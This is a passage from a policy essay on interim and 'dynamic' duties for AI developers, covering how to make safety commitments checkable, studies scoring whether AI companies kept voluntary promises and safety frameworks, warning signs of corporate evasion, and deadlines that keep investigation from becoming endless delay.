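An agent that can't achieve a reform now may be able to make it achievable later. Gilabert uses the term "dynamic duties" for duties to expand what agents can do so that they can meet more ambitious principles of justice in future. If the ministry can't hire two hundred inspectors because the country has only thirty qualified engineers, the clothing company could pay for a training college.

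Dynamic duties are a good reply to the claim that an unattainable reform demands nothing of anyone. In *Doing Our Best*, Tremblay D'Ettorre asks the harder question of whether people can have a duty to work towards something that may never become feasible, and suggests that climate justice may require this. An agent need not settle that question if the preparation would be useful anyway, just as the engineers could make factories safer even if the ministry never hired them.

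The weakness of a dynamic duty is that almost any pursuit of power can be presented as fulfilling it. A developer can say that it must build the most capable models now to influence safety later. This might be true, but the ability it is building can also serve its profits, and it may keep postponing using that influence. This excuse is much harder to make if the ability belongs to other people or is useful for little except reform. Unlike a larger data centre, which meets neither condition, a method that lets outsiders confirm that a company has stopped training a model meets both.

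### Writing a duty that someone can breach

A promise to "investigate the risks" is no more specific than "do something about low pay". Vague promises can make matters worse. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, found that at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, mostly too abstract to guide anyone, and warned that companies' declarations gave policymakers a reason not to regulate.

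To make a breach recognisable, a duty needs a named act, a date, the evidence that will show whether the agent complied, a list of permitted excuses, and a judge outside the organisation. The five interim duties might look like this for an AI developer:

| Duty | Act and deadline | Evidence | Permitted excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Have outsiders test each new model for hacking ability before staff use it widely | Dated test reports and access logs | The testers are more than ten days late |
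| Disclose | Report every serious incident to the government within 15 days | The report and the company's incident log | A written request for delay from a court or the police |
| Not obstruct | Publish all requests to legislators and payments to lobbying groups each month | Lobbying filings and accounts | None |
| Signal | Offer by 1 March to delay the next training run by 60 days if three of four named rivals do so | A signed offer with a third party | Regulators forbid the offer |
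| Build ability | Show by 30 June that outsiders can confirm when a training run has stopped | A live test with evaluators | Equipment failure, with a new test within 30 days |

The company should have to list its excuses in advance, because almost anything can look like a good excuse afterwards. Outsiders should also be able to confirm each excuse, as they could with "the testers are late" but not with "the technology is moving too fast." The offer to rivals could raise the antitrust problems discussed earlier, so a company might have to ask regulators first.

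The hardest part of checking is choosing the evaluator. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which AI companies define what safety means, assess whether they have achieved it and interpret the results. An evaluator that the company can dismiss for an unfavorable report is only a slight improvement. A better one would have guaranteed funding and access, and the right to publish its conclusions without the company's approval.

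The law can provide both someone to judge whether a company has complied and a penalty if it hasn't. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Even the maximum fine is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Fining companies for breaking their own commitments also gives them a reason to promise less, unless the law sets a minimum.

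### Have AI companies kept their promises?

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and scored every answer independently. They agreed about three quarters of the time before discussing their differences. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft.

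A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. Some high scores are also uninformative. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also can't show whether the companies would have done the same things without promising to.

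Twenty companies made more specific promises around the Seoul AI summit in 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or release a model whose risks they couldn't keep below a set level. Anyone can check whether a framework exists. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty had not published one. Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai still hadn't by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

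A company can publish a framework without promising much in it. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks that existed against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. In many frameworks, the company says only that it "may consider" a serious step such as pausing. The standard is deliberately demanding, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write one of the frameworks. The scores also measure only what companies wrote, which can differ from what they did. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its tests, despite having committed to share the results.

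The Future of Life Institute also assesses conduct. For its July 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators. No company got more than a C+. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. The grades depend on how each expert weighed the evidence, most of which came from the companies. The indicators also include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and endorsed a statement against superintelligence that the institute organised, so a low grade partly reflects disagreement with the institute.

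The newest study, *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive frameworks from seven companies. Of the important changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document. For 64% of the changes, readers of the company's own account of the revision couldn't learn what had changed or couldn't learn in which direction. For 30%, they couldn't learn even what kind of commitment had changed. Companies were more likely to leave out changes that weakened a commitment (70%) than changes that strengthened one (52%).

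In one case, Google DeepMind had set a threshold at AI that substantially accelerates research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. The new version dropped the number, but the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its definitions.

Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the coding, including the coding of Anthropic's own documents, and no other person coded the changes independently. Different models disagreed about whether an announcement was specific enough, though they agreed much more about whether a commitment had become weaker. An omission also doesn't prove that a company intended to hide anything. Zhu proposes that companies list every important change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, which would be useful whatever their motive. California already requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but a company can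 explain why it revised a document without listing what it removed.

### Signs of evasion

An agent can meet a checkable duty and still avoid a larger one. Four patterns should make an outsider suspect this, although each can have an innocent explanation.

- **It is powerful in some settings and helpless in others.** The clothing company tells shareholders that it persuaded the ministry to hire fifty inspectors, then tells the dyers that it has no influence there. A developer might tell investors that it leads the field and critics that it can't affect the pace. Both claims could be true, but the developer should then give both audiences the same estimate of its lead.
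- **Its reforms cost only its rivals.** A careful company may already do what it wants the law to require, so one such proposal proves little. Ten in a row, with none that would cost the company anything, are much harder to explain.
- **Its conditions can never be met.** If five companies decide independently and each is 80% likely to agree to a pause, there is a 33% chance that all five will agree and a 74% chance that at least four will. With ten companies, the chance of unanimity is 11%. A company that insists on unanimity should explain why four out of five wouldn't be enough.
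- **It changes its promises when they start to bind.** In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the limits for hacking ability in the company's draft framework, as Stelling and colleagues point out. The final version, published in August, had no such limits. Anthropic's revision of its pause commitment is less clear-cut, because the company explained its reasons publicly. A company can have good reasons to change a promise, but it should announce the change before it gets the test result that would have triggered the promise.

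### Studying the problem forever

The obvious objection to interim duties is that a powerful agent could use them as an excuse for delay. It could commission a study, publish it, announce that it is willing to cooperate, and then commission another study, while dyers continued to get burned.

The campaign example shows why a company eventually can't claim that it has no duty to act because it doesn't know enough. If the test that is right 80% of the time predicts no backlash, the chance of a backlash falls from 70% to about 37%, and the campaign's expected value rises to about $103 million. A second study that was certain to be right would add at most $55 million, by saving the company from a campaign that would backfire. If waiting for that study meant more than a 35% chance of missing the vote, the company should campaign now.

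A duty to investigate therefore needs a deadline and a default action the agent must take if the question is still open by then. Leon Sullivan's deadline for ending apartheid worked in a similar way. A developer could promise that if it can't show by 1 June that a new model is safe to use in its own research, it will wait another 60 days before using it. The developer would then have a reason to finish the investigation on time, since missing the deadline would delay its use of the model.

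The default shouldn't be so severe that an honest failure to find an answer ruins the developer, or so mild that the developer prefers not to know. People will disagree about where to set it, and the developer shouldn't decide. If the open question is about values, the developer's duty is instead to refer it, by a fixed date, to people with the authority to answer it.

An agent with interim duties must also still meet the definite duties it already has. The clothing company may need a year to work out whether it can get the country an inspectorate, but it can tell without a study that the workers who dye its cloth should have gloves.
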